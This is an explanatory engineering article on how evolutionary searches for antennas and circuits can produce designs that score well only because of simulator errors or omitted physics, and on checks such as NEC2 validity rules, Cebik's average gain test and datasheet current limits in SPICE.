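# How to detect evolved circuits and antennas that work only in the simulator

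## How a design can score well in a simulator and fail when built

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by scoring many candidates, keeping the best, and varying them to make the next candidates. Engineers have used these algorithms since the mid-1990s to design radio antennas and electronic circuits, and the results often look unlike anything a person would draw. One evolved design, a small antenna of bent wire, flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006. Building every candidate would be slow and expensive, so most searches score them in a simulator, a program that calculates how a design would behave. Simulators use approximations that are inaccurate for some designs. Such a design can score well because of a simulator artefact, which is performance that comes only from an error or omission in the model and would be absent in the built device.

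### The search loop and the simulators inside it

Linden (1997), in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, describes the search loop for wire antennas. The program starts with a set of designs, usually random, and stores each as a string of numbers (for a crooked wire, the coordinates of the bends). For each design it writes an input file, runs the simulator and reads the output, which a formula called the fitness function turns into a single score. The program then ranks the designs, drops the poor ones, and makes new ones by mixing the strings of the good ones and changing a few numbers at random. Linden's searches for a crooked-wire antenna took about 3,750 simulations each with one way of coding the design, and a single run with another coding took about 25,000. No person looks at the designs during the search, so an engineer who would spot two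 wires passing through each other sees only the winning design.

For antennas, the score usually depends on gain and impedance match. Gain compares the power an antenna sends in one direction with what an isotropic radiator, an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions, would send there from the same input power. Engineers state this ratio in decibels (dB), ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 3 dB is about a doubling and 20 dB is a factor of 100. They write dBi to show that the comparison is with an isotropic radiator. An antenna's impedance is roughly the ratio of voltage to current where the cable joins it. If this differs from the cable's impedance, most commonly 50 ohms, part of the signal reflects back instead of entering the antenna. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) measures this mismatch as the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest, so a perfect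 match gives 1. Linden considers a VSWR of up to 3 adequate for many low-power uses but wants less than 1.5 or 2 where power matters.

The program that computes a design's electrical or electromagnetic behaviour is the solver. Linden used NEC2, a version of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which works by the method of moments. As Burke and Poggio (1981), in *Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)*, explain, it cuts each wire into short straight segments and assumes that the current along a segment follows a constant plus a sine and a cosine. Matching current and charge where segments meet leaves one unknown amplitude per segment. Current in any segment produces an electric field at all the others, and along the surface of a perfect conductor the total field must be zero. Writing that condition at the centre of every segment gives as many equations as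 unknowns:

[G][A] = [E]

Here A lists the unknown current amplitudes, E comes from the field that the source applies at each segment, and each entry of G links the current amplitude of one segment to the field at another. The program solves for A, then calculates gain and impedance from the currents. To keep G simple, NEC2 normally treats the current as a filament on the wire's axis, flowing only lengthwise. This thin-wire approximation is accurate when the wire's radius is small compared with the segment length and the wavelength. The equations usually have a solution even if the wires don't form a sensible object, and the program still prints a gain.

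SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators, works from a list of components and the nodes they connect, with no geometry. The *SPICE Version 2G User's Guide*, by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues, says that the program calculates steady voltages and currents, the response to small signals at each frequency, and behaviour over time. Transistors and diodes do not respond in proportion to voltage, so the program starts from an estimate and corrects it repeatedly until the node voltages settle to within 0.1% or a microvolt, whichever is larger. It models these devices with built-in formulas whose parameters the user supplies.

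### Four causes of failure

A solver gives wrong numbers when a design lies outside the range where its approximations hold. In an invented example, a search produces an antenna with a cluster of stubs, each 1 mm long and 2 mm thick. The solver treats the current in each stub as a thin filament, which is a poor approximation for a piece of metal wider than it is long, and it calculates a gain of 14 dBi for an antenna that would have 5 dBi when built. Linden encountered a real case when two branching antennas from an early run showed gains of 20.7 dBi. Without measurements, Linden judged the figure almost certainly false because the wires almost certainly touched at places other than segment ends, which the solver, NEC2, does not allow. Linden thought the shape of the radiation pattern was more trustworthy than the absolute gain.

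When the circuit simulator SPICE fails to converge on a solution, it prints the voltages from its last iteration. Vladimirescu and colleagues warn that these may be far from the solution. A scoring program that reads them without checking whether SPICE converged may therefore rank the circuit on wrong voltages.

A design can also fail when built because the model leaves out some physics, even if the solver works perfectly. For example, a search in SPICE might evolve a filter with a very sharp cut-off from ideal inductors, which have no resistance. SPICE would solve that circuit correctly, but real inductors are coils of wire with resistance, which rounds off the response near the cut-off and weakens the signal that should pass.

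The antenna counterpart is supergain, in which a small antenna appears to have the directivity of a much larger one. Linden explains that it depends on very strong fields that store energy close to the wires. These fields cause no resistive losses if the simulated wires are perfect conductors, but in real metal, resistance makes them impossible beyond a certain point. A rule of thumb puts the threshold at a gain of 4a/λ, where 2a is the antenna's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. Exceeding the threshold is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a design will fail. Linden built and tested a Yagi antenna (a row of parallel rods) 5.16 wavelengths long that showed 17 dB of gain, against a threshold of about 10.2 dB.

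Engineers often leave physics out on purpose. Linden optimised antennas over an infinite ground plane (the conducting surface beneath the antenna) because NEC2 could simulate it in seconds, while simulating the real sheet, which was 1.2 metres square, took more than 24 hours. The gain of one crooked-wire antenna varied by about 1 dB over most of the sky in simulation, but by about 5 dB when measured.

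Some designs work as simulated only if the workshop builds them exactly as drawn. For example, a hypothetical 2 GHz antenna with a bandwidth of 0.5% works only within 5 MHz either side of its centre frequency. If the workshop makes every dimension 1% too large, which is 0.75 mm on a 75 mm wire, the centre frequency drops by about 20 MHz and the antenna misses its intended band entirely. Linden warns that any antenna with a bandwidth below 1% needs very precise fabrication.

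The remaining cause is a requirement missing from the fitness function. Suppose a search scores antennas only on gain in one direction, and the winner has a VSWR of 10. About two-thirds of the transmitter's power then reflects back down the cable. NEC2 calculates gain from the power that enters the antenna, so the reflected power does not lower the score. NEC2 calculates the bad impedance correctly and prints it in the output file, but the fitness function does not use it. A perfect simulator would therefore produce the same winner. Linden warns that the algorithm optimises only the characteristics in the fitness function, so any characteristic the engineer omits is left to chance.

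Checks for model errors often also expose a missing requirement, because an engineer looks at a new set of results. For example, the engineer sees the VSWR immediately after connecting a prototype to a test instrument, or sees the impedance next to the gain after entering the design in a second solver.

### Why searching makes the error worse

The score of any candidate has two parts:

simulated score = true performance + error

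An engineer who draws one antenna and simulates it has no particular reason to expect a positive error. But a search picks the candidate with the highest simulated score, which can come from a good design, a positive error, or both. The winner's error therefore tends to be positive even if the errors of all the candidates average zero. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that the same effect applies to decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased.

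To see the size of the effect, take 10,000 candidates, a number between Linden's 3,750 and 25,000. Suppose they all have the same true gain, and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 dB. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral that yields the expected largest of n draws:

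E = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. For n = 10,000 it comes to 3.85. (A rough check is that one normal draw in 10,000 exceeds 3.72 standard deviations, so the largest of 10,000 ought to lie near there.) The winner looks about 3.85 dB better than it is. In plain power, the simulator credits it with 2.4 times what it really sends in the chosen direction, and the search has achieved nothing, since all the candidates were equally good.

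The number of candidates affects the inflation less than the size of the errors does. For errors with a standard deviation of 1 dB, halving the ranges tabulated in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an inflation of 0.85 dB for three candidates, 1.54 dB for ten and 2.51 dB for a hundred. Going from a hundred to 10,000 adds only another 1.34 dB. The inflation grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so at 2 dB a search of 10,000 candidates overstates the winner's score by 7.7 dB.

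None of the assumptions quite holds in practice. Real candidates differ in true gain, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If the true gains in the illustration also followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the winner's expected overstatement would fall from 3.85 dB to about 1.2 dB, because the winner would be selected mostly for its true gain. Late in a run, however, the survivors tend to be close relatives with similar true gains, so the reduction is much smaller.

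The more serious assumption is that errors are independent. Simulating the same design twice gives the same error, and similar designs tend to have similar errors, so large errors cluster in particular regions of the design space. Suppose that one random candidate in a thousand has wires that cross, and that the crossing adds a false 15 dB. Ten thousand candidates will include about ten of these, and all ten will outrank every sound design. Their offspring inherit the crossed wires, and within a few generations the population may contain little else. The 3.85 dB figure is therefore not an upper limit, because it applies to errors that are small, scattered and unrelated to the shape of the design, which is close to the best case.

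To save solver time, Linden used a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the solver, and ran into clustered error. The surrogate was a regression fitted to the scores of recent candidates, and Linden used it to predict which offspring were worth simulating. Offspring with excellent predicted scores often turned out to be poor when simulated in NEC2, because they lay outside the range of the fitted data, where the regression often overestimated scores. The method still saved about a quarter of the solver runs. Linden simulated every offspring that the regression selected as a parent, so a false prediction wasted one run and had no further effect.

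Linden also recommends using a less accurate simulator if it is much faster, arguing that a genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary algorithm in the thesis, needs only the correct ranking of candidates, not accurate scores. This holds when the error is about the same for every candidate, since subtracting 3 dB from every score doesn't change the ranking. It doesn't hold when the error is large for a few kinds of design and small for the rest, which are the conditions that produce artefacts.

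### What each check is for

A useful check has to change something or apply a rule from outside the score, because repeating an identical simulation cannot expose an error that recurs every time. Rules that reject designs outside the simulator's known valid range target numerical error and, in circuits, components working beyond what their models cover. Repeating the simulation with a finer mesh or time step targets numerical error, and repeating it with a fuller model targets physics that the first model left out. An independent solver, whose errors should differ from those of the first, mainly targets numerical error, along with any physics that only the first solver omits. Tolerance analysis, which estimates performance when dimensions or component values vary as they do in manufacture, targets designs that depend on exact dimensions. A prototype can reveal all four causes, but only in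 the quantities measured and only for the copy tested.

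## Validity rules and power-balance checks for wire antennas

The quickest check on an evolved wire antenna is a short program that compares the lengths, radii and spacings of its wires with the range in which the solver is accurate. This needs no further simulation. The average gain test, a power-balance check, takes one extra calculation per design and shows whether the simulated antenna radiates as much power as is fed into it.

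### The rules and the reasons for them

Linden compiled NEC2's limits in an appendix to the thesis, using the program's documentation and later studies. Most of these limits concern the segments that NEC2 divides each wire into.

A segment should be no longer than a tenth of a wavelength, or 36 degrees of the wave's cycle. NEC2 checks the field only at each segment's centre, so the segment length determines how closely the solution follows the real current. Linden quotes a looser limit of a fifth of a wavelength where the current is weak and changes smoothly. *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, part of the NEC2 user's guide, also gives a tenth, and advises using no more segments than accuracy requires because running time rises quickly as segments are added.

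Segments can also be too short for their thickness. According to Linden's list, a segment must be longer than twice the wire's radius for 1% accuracy, and longer than half the radius for reasonable results. The thin-wire approximation treats the current as a filament, which poorly represents a short, thick segment. Dividing a wire into more and more segments will therefore eventually make the results less accurate.

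*Within the Lines*, a guide to NEC2's limits, puts the 1% threshold at eight radii (four diameters) rather than two. The larger figure applies to NEC2's default filament model, and two radii are enough with the extended kernel, an option that spreads the current around the wire's surface. *Notes on antenna simulation using NEC-2* (2012), from the magazine of the Spanish amateur radio union (URE), found minimum segment lengths of one, two and four diameters in different manuals. An engineer drawing an antenna by hand can avoid the disputed range, but a search will go into it if the score improves there.

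Segment length also has a lower limit that depends on the wavelength. Over a very short segment, the cosine term in NEC2's formula for the current is almost the same as the constant term. At a thousandth of a wavelength, the two differ by at most 5 parts in a million, so they are barely distinguishable in the calculation. Linden gives that length as the lower limit and adds that false circulating currents may appear below 1/250 of a wavelength.

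The wire's circumference should be much smaller than the wavelength, because NEC2 assumes the current is the same all the way round the wire. On a thick wire, opposite sides can carry different currents.

Wires may join only at the ends of segments. If two wires cross in mid-segment, the real wires touch and current can pass between them, but the model does not connect them. The centre of one segment may also fall inside the other wire, very close to its filament, where the calculated field becomes extremely large. Linden warns of large errors in that case.

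Parallel wires that are close together need to be divided into segments in the same way. Near a wire, the calculated field differs between the middle of a segment and its ends. If the segments don't line up, each centre samples a different part of the neighbouring segment, and the error varies along the wire. URE also recommends spacing the wires at least several diameters apart.

### The permitted range at 8.47 GHz

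NASA's ST5 antenna provides realistic dimensions. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, give a transmit frequency of 8.47 GHz and use a wire radius of 0.032 cm in their examples. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency:

λ = (29.98 × 10⁹ cm/s) / (8.47 × 10⁹ Hz) = 3.54 cm

A tenth of this wavelength is 0.354 cm, the maximum segment length. Twice the radius is 0.064 cm, the minimum under Linden's figure. The λ/250 limit is only 0.014 cm, so it has no effect. The circumference is 0.2 cm, or about 6% of a wavelength, which is acceptable. The transmit frequency sets the maximum segment length because the wavelength is longer at the receive frequency of 7.2 GHz.

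With the extended kernel, segments may be between 0.064 and 0.354 cm long, so a straight 1 cm wire can have anything from 3 to 15 of them. Without it, the minimum rises to 0.256 cm and the same wire must have exactly three. The ST5 designs start with a vertical feed wire of 0.4 cm, which cannot be divided within the limits without the extended kernel, because one segment is too long and two are too short. This shows how narrow the range becomes when the frequency is high and the wire fairly thick. It is not evidence against the ST5 antenna, since Lohn and colleagues used NEC4, which has its own limits, and a length slightly outside a rule of thumb causes only a slight error. A search that can put bends anywhere will also produce wires shorter than 0.064 cm, which no choice of segments can make valid.

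### Enforcing the rules during a search

One approach is to use an encoding, the scheme that turns a string of numbers into a design, that cannot produce designs that break a given rule. Lohn and colleagues evolved a single arm inside one quadrant and rotated copies of it into the other three. They did this for symmetry, but it also kept different arms from crossing. Wires within an arm could still cross. In a later account of the ST5 work, Linden, Hornby and colleagues add that all wires in a run had the same radius. This avoids joints between thick and thin wires, where NEC2 loses precision according to URE.

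Linden had built a rule against crossed wires into an encoding for flat antennas, because crossings could make NEC2 report no gain or a falsely high gain. The program drew wires between points in a plane and skipped any wire that would intersect an earlier one.

The branching "tree" antennas in the same thesis had no such rule. Linden was searching for a feed antenna for the Arecibo radio telescope, with a beam 60 degrees wide. Each tree was built from wires 0.075 wavelengths long with one segment each, so the segments met the maximum-length rule. Linden kept the trees almost flat to control polarization but allowed some depth so that fewer wires would cross. Even so, the two published winners were tangles, and Linden dismissed their 20.7 dBi gains because of touching wires. In this reported case, a validity rule exposed suspicious winners, though a person applied the rule after the run.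 Linden did not confirm the error with a repaired model or a prototype, and recommended restricting the trees in future searches.

A search can instead reject invalid designs as they appear. In the ST5 runs, a random design entered the first generation only if NEC4 could simulate it. Rejection is simple, but it becomes wasteful as designs grow. If each pair of wires in a random design has an independent 1% chance of crossing, 64% of designs with 10 wires (45 pairs) are valid, but only 5% of designs with 25 wires (300 pairs) are.

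*Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms* (Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024), a progress report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes an early check for short circuits. The algorithm builds antennas from boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres, attached to either side of the point where the signal enters. Whenever it adds or changes a shape, collision-detection software blocks any overlap between shapes on opposite sides, which would short the antenna. A shorted antenna performs badly in both simulation and reality, so the check mostly saves simulation time and does little to catch designs that work only in the simulator. Rolla and colleagues acknowledge that it also excludes some useful designs, such as loop dipoles, in which metal is meant to connect the two sides.

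The remaining approach is to keep invalid designs but subtract a penalty from their scores. This helps when a good design is one small change away from an invalid one, since the search can pass through the invalid design to reach it. But the penalty must be larger than the false gain. If a crossing adds 15 dB and the penalty is 10 dB, the crossed design still scores 5 dB higher than it should. Nobody knows the size of the false gain in advance, so rejection is safer for crossings, and penalties suit mild violations better, such as a segment 5% over the limit.

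### What the solver's own error messages miss

Discarding only the designs on which the solver stops can let invalid ones through. In *Warnings and Errors*, L. B. Cebik, a radio amateur who wrote a long series of columns on antenna modelling, ran deliberately faulty models in NEC2 and NEC4. NEC2 ran a model with two wires crossing in mid-segment without printing a warning. NEC4 can detect that fault, but a setting in the input file determines whether it then stops or just prints a message and continues. A search program that reads only the gain from the output file will miss the message.

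NEC4's check also has gaps. It prints a warning when parallel wires are so close that their surfaces overlap, or when the centre of one segment lies inside another. Cebik tried two sloping wires, each 6 mm in radius, whose axes were 13 mm apart at one end and 7 mm at the other. The wires overlapped over at least two or three segments at the narrow end, but NEC4 gave no warning, and the gain it calculated was almost 0.3 dB too low. In another model, two wires crossed at a safe distance but their insulation overlapped. NEC4 ran the model without one wire's insulation, so it simulated a different antenna from the one in the input file, and the only notice of this was a warning further down the output.

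The ST5 filter could therefore exclude designs that NEC4 failed to simulate, but not those that NEC4 simulated wrongly. An antenna could also satisfy every rule on segment length and spacing and still receive a wrong score because of a bug in the program. For example, LLNL, which develops NEC, lists among its corrections to NEC-5 a bug that produced incorrect gain when the model used a current source.

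### The average gain test

A lossless antenna must radiate exactly the power it receives. Strong gain in one direction has to come at the expense of others, so over the whole sphere the gain, as a plain power ratio, must average 1. Cebik, in *The Average Gain Test*, explains how to use this as a check. The engineer removes all resistance from the model, places it in free space or over a perfect ground plane, and calculates

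average gain = k × (power radiated / power supplied)

where k is 1 in free space and 2 over perfect ground. The ideal value over ground is 2 because all the power goes into the upper half of the sphere.

The test works because NEC calculates the two powers differently. It calculates the supplied power from the voltage and current at the source, and the radiated power from the distant field, which depends on the current in every wire. An error in the current near the source can therefore create a mismatch between the two. In *The Average Gain Test Revisited*, Cebik samples the gain at one-degree steps over the sphere, which takes 181 × 361 = 65,341 directions. For a simple dipole, a straight wire fed at its centre, two-degree steps gave the same value of 0.9957 to four decimal places. Antennas with narrow beams need finer steps.

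Cebik's grading for free space treats values from 0.95 to 1.05 as a sign of a probably accurate model. Models down to 0.90 or up to 1.10 are usable for most purposes, and those below 0.80 or above 1.20 are suspect. To see what a value means for the gain, convert it to decibels:

gain error = 10 log₁₀(average gain)

Over perfect ground, the first step is to halve the value. Subtracting the error from the reported gain gives a corrected figure. This works if the radiation pattern has the right shape and only its overall level is wrong.

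Cebik's first example is a folded dipole, two close parallel wires joined at both ends. One wire is about 2 mm thick and the other 25 mm, a combination that NEC2 models inaccurately. NEC2 calculated a gain of 0.97 dBi. The average gain test gave 0.75, so a quarter of the supplied power was missing from the calculated field. This is an error of 10 log₁₀(0.75) = −1.25 dB, and subtracting it from the calculated gain gives a corrected gain of 0.97 − (−1.25) = 2.22 dBi. MININEC, a separate method-of-moments program, gave 2.2 dBi for the same antenna.

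The correction did not fix the impedance. The standard adjustment for an antenna at resonance is to multiply the source resistance by the test value, here 0.75. NEC2's resistance was already too low, at under 400 ohms compared with about 530 in MININEC, and this adjustment would reduce it to below 300.

A search for high gain would not have selected this folded dipole, because the error lowered its score. The danger is overstated gain, and Cebik's example of it is a dipole 25 mm thick beside an unconnected wire of the same thickness. With the wires 12 inches apart, NEC2 reported a gain of 2.2 dBi and the test value was 1.0003. At 4 inches the gain was 2.4 dBi and the test value 1.06. At 2 inches they were 3.3 dBi and 1.29, which gives a corrected gain of about 2.2 dBi. In a search that could vary the spacing, the score would rise steadily as the wires came together, although the corrected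 gain would hardly change.

Narrow angles between wires have a similar effect. In *Parallel Sources, Angular Junctions, and Average Gain*, Cebik modelled two dipoles that shared a source and narrowed the angle between them. At 90 degrees the test value was 1.01. At about 20 degrees NEC2 gave a gain of 2.96 dBi, more than a dipole can have in free space, and a test value of 1.24. NEC4's error was smaller, with a gain of 2.32 dBi and a test value of 1.07. When Cebik gave each dipole its own source wire, which removed the narrow junction, both programs gave 2.07 dBi.

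| NEC2 model | Reported gain (dBi) | Test value | Corrected gain (dBi) | Comparison gain (dBi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded dipole, unequal wires | 0.97 | 0.75 | 2.22 | 2.2 (MININEC) |
| Dipole 2 inches from another wire | 3.3 | 1.29 | 2.2 | 2.2 (wires 12 inches apart) |
| Two dipoles at about 20° | 2.96 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.07 (separate source wires) |
| Two-band loop antenna at 28.5 MHz | 11.31 | 1.46 | 9.65 | 12.04 (separate source wires) |

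The last row shows that the correction can be unreliable. The antenna's wire loops for two frequency bands met at a very narrow angle. The test correctly flagged the model, but the corrected gain was 2.4 dB below the figure Cebik obtained after rebuilding the source. The faulty model's impedance was also so extreme that an engineer might have concluded the antenna could not be built. A search using that model would probably have discarded a good design. A test value far from 1 is a reason to repair or reject the model, and the corrected gain is then only a rough guide.

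Linden gave no average gain for the tree antennas, but the target beam allows a rough estimate. A gain of 20.7 dBi is a power ratio of 117. If the gain stayed above half its peak across a beam 60 degrees wide in every plane, then it was at least 59 throughout a cone covering 6.7% of the sphere. Multiplying the two gives 3.9, so within the cone alone the antenna would have radiated nearly four times the power it received. Over a ground plane, the test value would have been at least 7.9, against an ideal of 2. The estimate assumes that the winners met their target, but the margin is so wide that they would probably have failed the test.

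### Using the test inside a search

The test takes little enough computing time to run on every candidate. Mladenov's *Nec optimization scripts* describes an optimiser for television antennas that does this with NEC2. By default, it applies the average-gain correction to each candidate's gain. It also checks the geometry, enforces a minimum gap between unconnected wires, and lets the user penalise models that need a large correction by including its size in the fitness function. In Cebik's example of a close pair of wires, the model with 2-inch spacing has a reported gain 1.1 dB higher than the model with 12-inch spacing. After correction, the gains are about equal, so even a small penalty ranks the sound 12-inch model first.

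The model in Mladenov's *nec.opt tutorial* includes an adjustable radius for the source wire, which the user can change until the test value reaches 1.0. A value tuned to 1.0 is weak evidence that the rest of the model is right. The tutorial itself goes straight on to the search with a starting antenna whose value is 1.03, an error of little more than 0.1 dB.

These safeguards are preventive, and Mladenov reports no false winner that they caught. Cebik built the faulty models by hand. Nobody seems to have published an evolved antenna along with a poor average gain value, so the evidence that a search would exploit this error consists of Linden's trees and the rise in reported gain in Cebik's examples.

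### Wrong models that pass

A model can pass the power-balance check and still be wrong. Cebik modelled a square loop with thick horizontal wires and thin vertical ones, and it scored 0.99, well within the best grade. But NEC2 gave an impedance of 170 ohms with a large reactive part, while MININEC gave about 135 ohms, and the NEC2 value changed widely with the number of segments. Another antenna, with thick arms and thin wire tails meeting at sharp angles, scored 0.96. Its results did not converge at any number of segments Cebik tried, and only repeating the simulation with different segmentation could reveal this. In both models the supplied and radiated powers agreed because they were calculated from the same wrong currents.

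A search can also exploit the error that the passing range allows. A value of 1.05 corresponds to a false gain of 0.21 dB, which hardly matters in a single hand-drawn antenna but is enough to decide the winner late in a run, when the best candidates differ by a tenth of a decibel.

A model can omit important physics without changing the test value. The test requires a lossless model, so it cannot detect a supergain design that would fail because of the resistance of real metal. It also cannot detect errors caused by modeling the ground plane as infinite. The extra ripple that Linden measured in the crooked-wire antenna's pattern came from reflections at the edges of the real metal sheet. An infinite ground plane has no edges, so the model omits these reflections, but its power can still balance perfectly.

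## Limits on currents, voltages and component models in evolved circuits

SPICE does not check whether a component exceeds its maximum current, voltage or power unless the user adds that check, so an evolved circuit can meet its target in simulation using a transistor that would burn out when switched on. Manufacturers publish these limits in datasheets, and a search program can compare them with SPICE's output after every simulation.

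### Why SPICE accepts a destructive current

In a bipolar transistor, a small current into one terminal, the base, controls a larger current between the other two, the collector and the emitter. The simplest equation for the collector current is

I_C = I_S exp(V_BE / V_T)

where V_BE is the voltage between base and emitter, V_T is about 25.9 mV at 27 °C, and I_S is a tiny constant for the particular transistor. If I_S is 10⁻¹⁴ A, then 0.6 V gives 0.12 mA and 0.9 V gives more than 10 A. That would destroy a small transistor, but the equation has no upper limit. SPICE's full model adds internal resistance and a loss of amplification at high currents, which slow the rise, but it has no term for failure.

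SPICE also normally keeps every component at the temperature the user sets, however much power it dissipates. For the 2N3904, a common small transistor, onsemi's *General Purpose Transistors* (2001) gives a chip temperature rise of 200 °C above the surrounding air per watt, and a maximum chip temperature of 150 °C. In air at 25 °C, the transistor can therefore dissipate (150 − 25)/200 = 0.625 W, which matches the datasheet's power rating. At 2 W, the real chip would heat toward 425 °C while the simulated one stayed at 27 °C. According to a later ON Semiconductor datasheet, a part stressed beyond its ratings may be damaged and may not work.

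Simulated sources can be unrealistically strong. SPICE's voltage source holds its voltage whatever current the circuit draws, so a 5 V source delivers 50 A to a 0.1 ohm resistor. A real battery's voltage would collapse because of its internal resistance. An ideal current source delivers its set current at any voltage, including voltages that nothing else in the circuit could provide.

SPICE also leaves out parasitic elements, which are unintended components created by the physical layout, unless the user lists them. McConaghy and Gielen, in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, give the example of the material between two unconnected wires on a chip, which can act as a capacitor. A stray capacitance of one picofarad across a 1 megohm resistor starts to bypass it at about 160 kHz. A search that favours large resistors could therefore produce an amplifier that is slower when built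 than in the simulator.

Transistor models are also less accurate in some conditions than in others. McConaghy and Gielen mention faults at the boundaries between operating regions, which are ranges of voltages in which a transistor behaves in a particular way. Human designers avoid the regions they know the models handle badly, but an unrestricted search can use them. The standard SPICE model of a bipolar transistor also omits breakdown between emitter and base. In the 2N3904, that junction is rated for 6 V in reverse. Well above that voltage, the real junction conducts, but the simulated one still blocks current.

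### Forstén's inverter and voltage reference

Henrik Forstén, an engineer who wrote a program to evolve circuits with SPICE, described two winning circuits that had such problems. This is his own report, and all its figures come from simulation.

The first circuit was an inverter, whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. Forstén allowed up to four components, chosen from complementary 2N3904 and 2N3906 transistors and resistors between 0.1 ohm and 10 megohms. The supply was 5 V, and SPICE stepped the input from 0 to 5 V. The score depended on how well the output switched at 2.5 V. The last big improvement came in generation 78, after nine minutes, though Forstén let the search run for six and a half hours. The best circuit switched as required and resembled the standard inverter in digital chips, apart from one transistor that did nothing.

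Forstén then plotted the currents, which had not counted toward the score. The circuit drew up to 200 mA from the supply, and 210 mA flowed into the base of one 2N3904 when the input was at 5 V. Forstén thought a real transistor would probably break.

The datasheets support that judgement, mainly because of the base current. Philips Semiconductors' *NPN switching transistor 2N3904* (1999) allows a collector current of 200 mA continuously and 300 mA in short peaks, but a peak base current of only 100 mA. The base current was more than twice its limit, while the supply current would just reach the continuous collector limit if it all went through one transistor. If the input drove the base directly and the emitter was grounded, as in the standard inverter, the base current alone would produce 5 V × 0.21 A = 1.05 W of heat. At 200 °C per watt, the chip would reach about 235 °C.

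In that arrangement the base current comes from the input signal, so a limit on supply current would not apply to it. Giving the simulated input source a realistic internal resistance would limit it. With 1 kilohm, for instance, the source could deliver no more than 5 mA, and the simulation would show whether the inverter still switched.

Forstén's second circuit was a voltage reference, which should hold its output steady when the supply voltage or temperature changes. The target was 2.5 V for any supply from 4 to 10 V, at both 27 and 60 °C, using at most eight components. The winning circuit was not very accurate, and it included a 20 ohm resistor that drew a large current at high supply voltages. With 10 V across it, the resistor would carry 0.5 A and dissipate 5 W.

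Forstén replaced it with a 10 kilohm resistor. The supply current fell to between 0.5 and 1.4 mA, but the output also fell, to about 1.3 V. The circuit was no longer a 2.5 V reference, so the search would have needed a power target from the start.

Next, Forstén connected loads to the modified circuit. A 100 kilohm load reduced the output from 1.3 to 1.25 V, and with 1 kilohm the reference stopped working properly. In the first test, a current of 12.5 microamps caused a drop of 0.05 V, which implies an output resistance of roughly 4 kilohms. If that resistance stayed constant, a 1 kilohm load would pull the output down to about 0.26 V. Forstén plotted the effect of loads only after the change, so the original circuit, with its 20 ohm resistor, may have held its voltage better.

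SPICE calculated the effect of the load correctly once Forstén included one. The weak output was therefore caused by a missing requirement, not a simulator artefact. No current limit would expose it, because the modified circuit draws very little current. Forstén used none of the checks in the table during the search, so the table shows what each would have caught in principle.

| Problem | Limit on each transistor | Target for supply power | Load test |
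|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter: 210 mA into a base | Yes | Not if the input supplies it | No |
| Inverter: 200 mA from the supply | Borderline | Yes | No |
| Reference: current through the 20 ohm resistor | No, unless resistors have limits too | Yes | No |
| Modified reference: output falls under load | No | No | Yes |

The limit for each transistor also depends on the part. A large power transistor might survive the inverter's currents, and the circuit would then stay within its limit while still wasting about a watt. The program has to check the whole simulated range. Forstén's base current peaked at one end of the input sweep, so a check at the 2.5 V switching point could have missed it. In a simulation over time, a brief spike can fall between two time steps.

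### Koza's unculled circuits and the 16-part score

John Koza's group at Stanford evolved some of the best-known circuits in the field using genetic programming, in which each candidate is a small program that builds a circuit. The group deliberately ran its earlier searches without current limits. *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues) states that none of the group's previous runs removed circuits that drew enormous currents, or circuits with no connection to the input, output or power supply.

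Their reason was that they wanted to show what evolution could do with as little human knowledge of electronics as possible, an approach they call "clean hands". They add that this is irrelevant to an engineer who needs a working circuit. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, a set of slides by Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004), says that the earlier searches already dealt with dangling components and isolated pieces of circuit. The admission means that a good score was no evidence of a reasonable current, but it concerns the candidates that the searches allowed and doesn't establish that the published winners drew enormous currents.

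The group's later project aimed at commercial amplifiers such as the LM124, and its first reported target was a simpler amplifier with 40 dB of gain. The searches now removed circuits that lacked necessary connections or drew excessive current from either power supply. Koza and colleagues recommend restricting resistor and capacitor values to about three orders of magnitude, where earlier work had allowed ten. Every candidate started with a differential pair, a standard arrangement of transistors that amplifies the difference between two inputs.

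This score combined 16 measurements from five simulated test set-ups, whereas previous scores for evolved circuits had rarely combined as many as four. The measurements included supply current, the current drawn by the inputs, the range of the output voltage, and the output under two different loads. Forstén's reference lacked this kind of load test.

If gain, offset and distortion have equal weight in the score, the search can get stuck on plain wires. A wire amplifies nothing, but it scores well on the other two because it adds no distortion or unwanted offset. The group therefore gave a large reward for the first 10 dB of gain. For most other requirements, it penalized a circuit only for falling short, and it scaled the penalties so that a likely worst case added 30,000 points.

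The best circuit of the first run, from generation 120, met every specification except supply current, which was 30 mA. If that current flowed between the +15 V and −15 V supplies, the circuit would consume 0.9 W. The score included supply current, but the penalty was too small to force it down. For example, if the penalty were proportional to current, 30 mA would add only 90 points with an assumed worst case of 10 A, but 9,000 points with a worst case of 100 mA. In a second run, Koza and colleagues used a scale for supply current that they considered more realistic. The best circuit from that run met the supply-current requirement but drew 112 nanoamps at its inputs, above the limit of 80.

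These results show that a search can limit current if current has enough weight in the score. But they come from simulation, and the first winner still relied on ideal parts. It met the load requirement after the search added an ideal current source that supplied 1.37 mA in the final circuit. Another source supplied 13.7 picoamps, a hundred million times less. A manufacturer would have to build each source from real components, and leakage in a real transistor can exceed 13.7 picoamps. Limiting supply current does not ensure that such sources are practical.

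### Trusted blocks and operating regions

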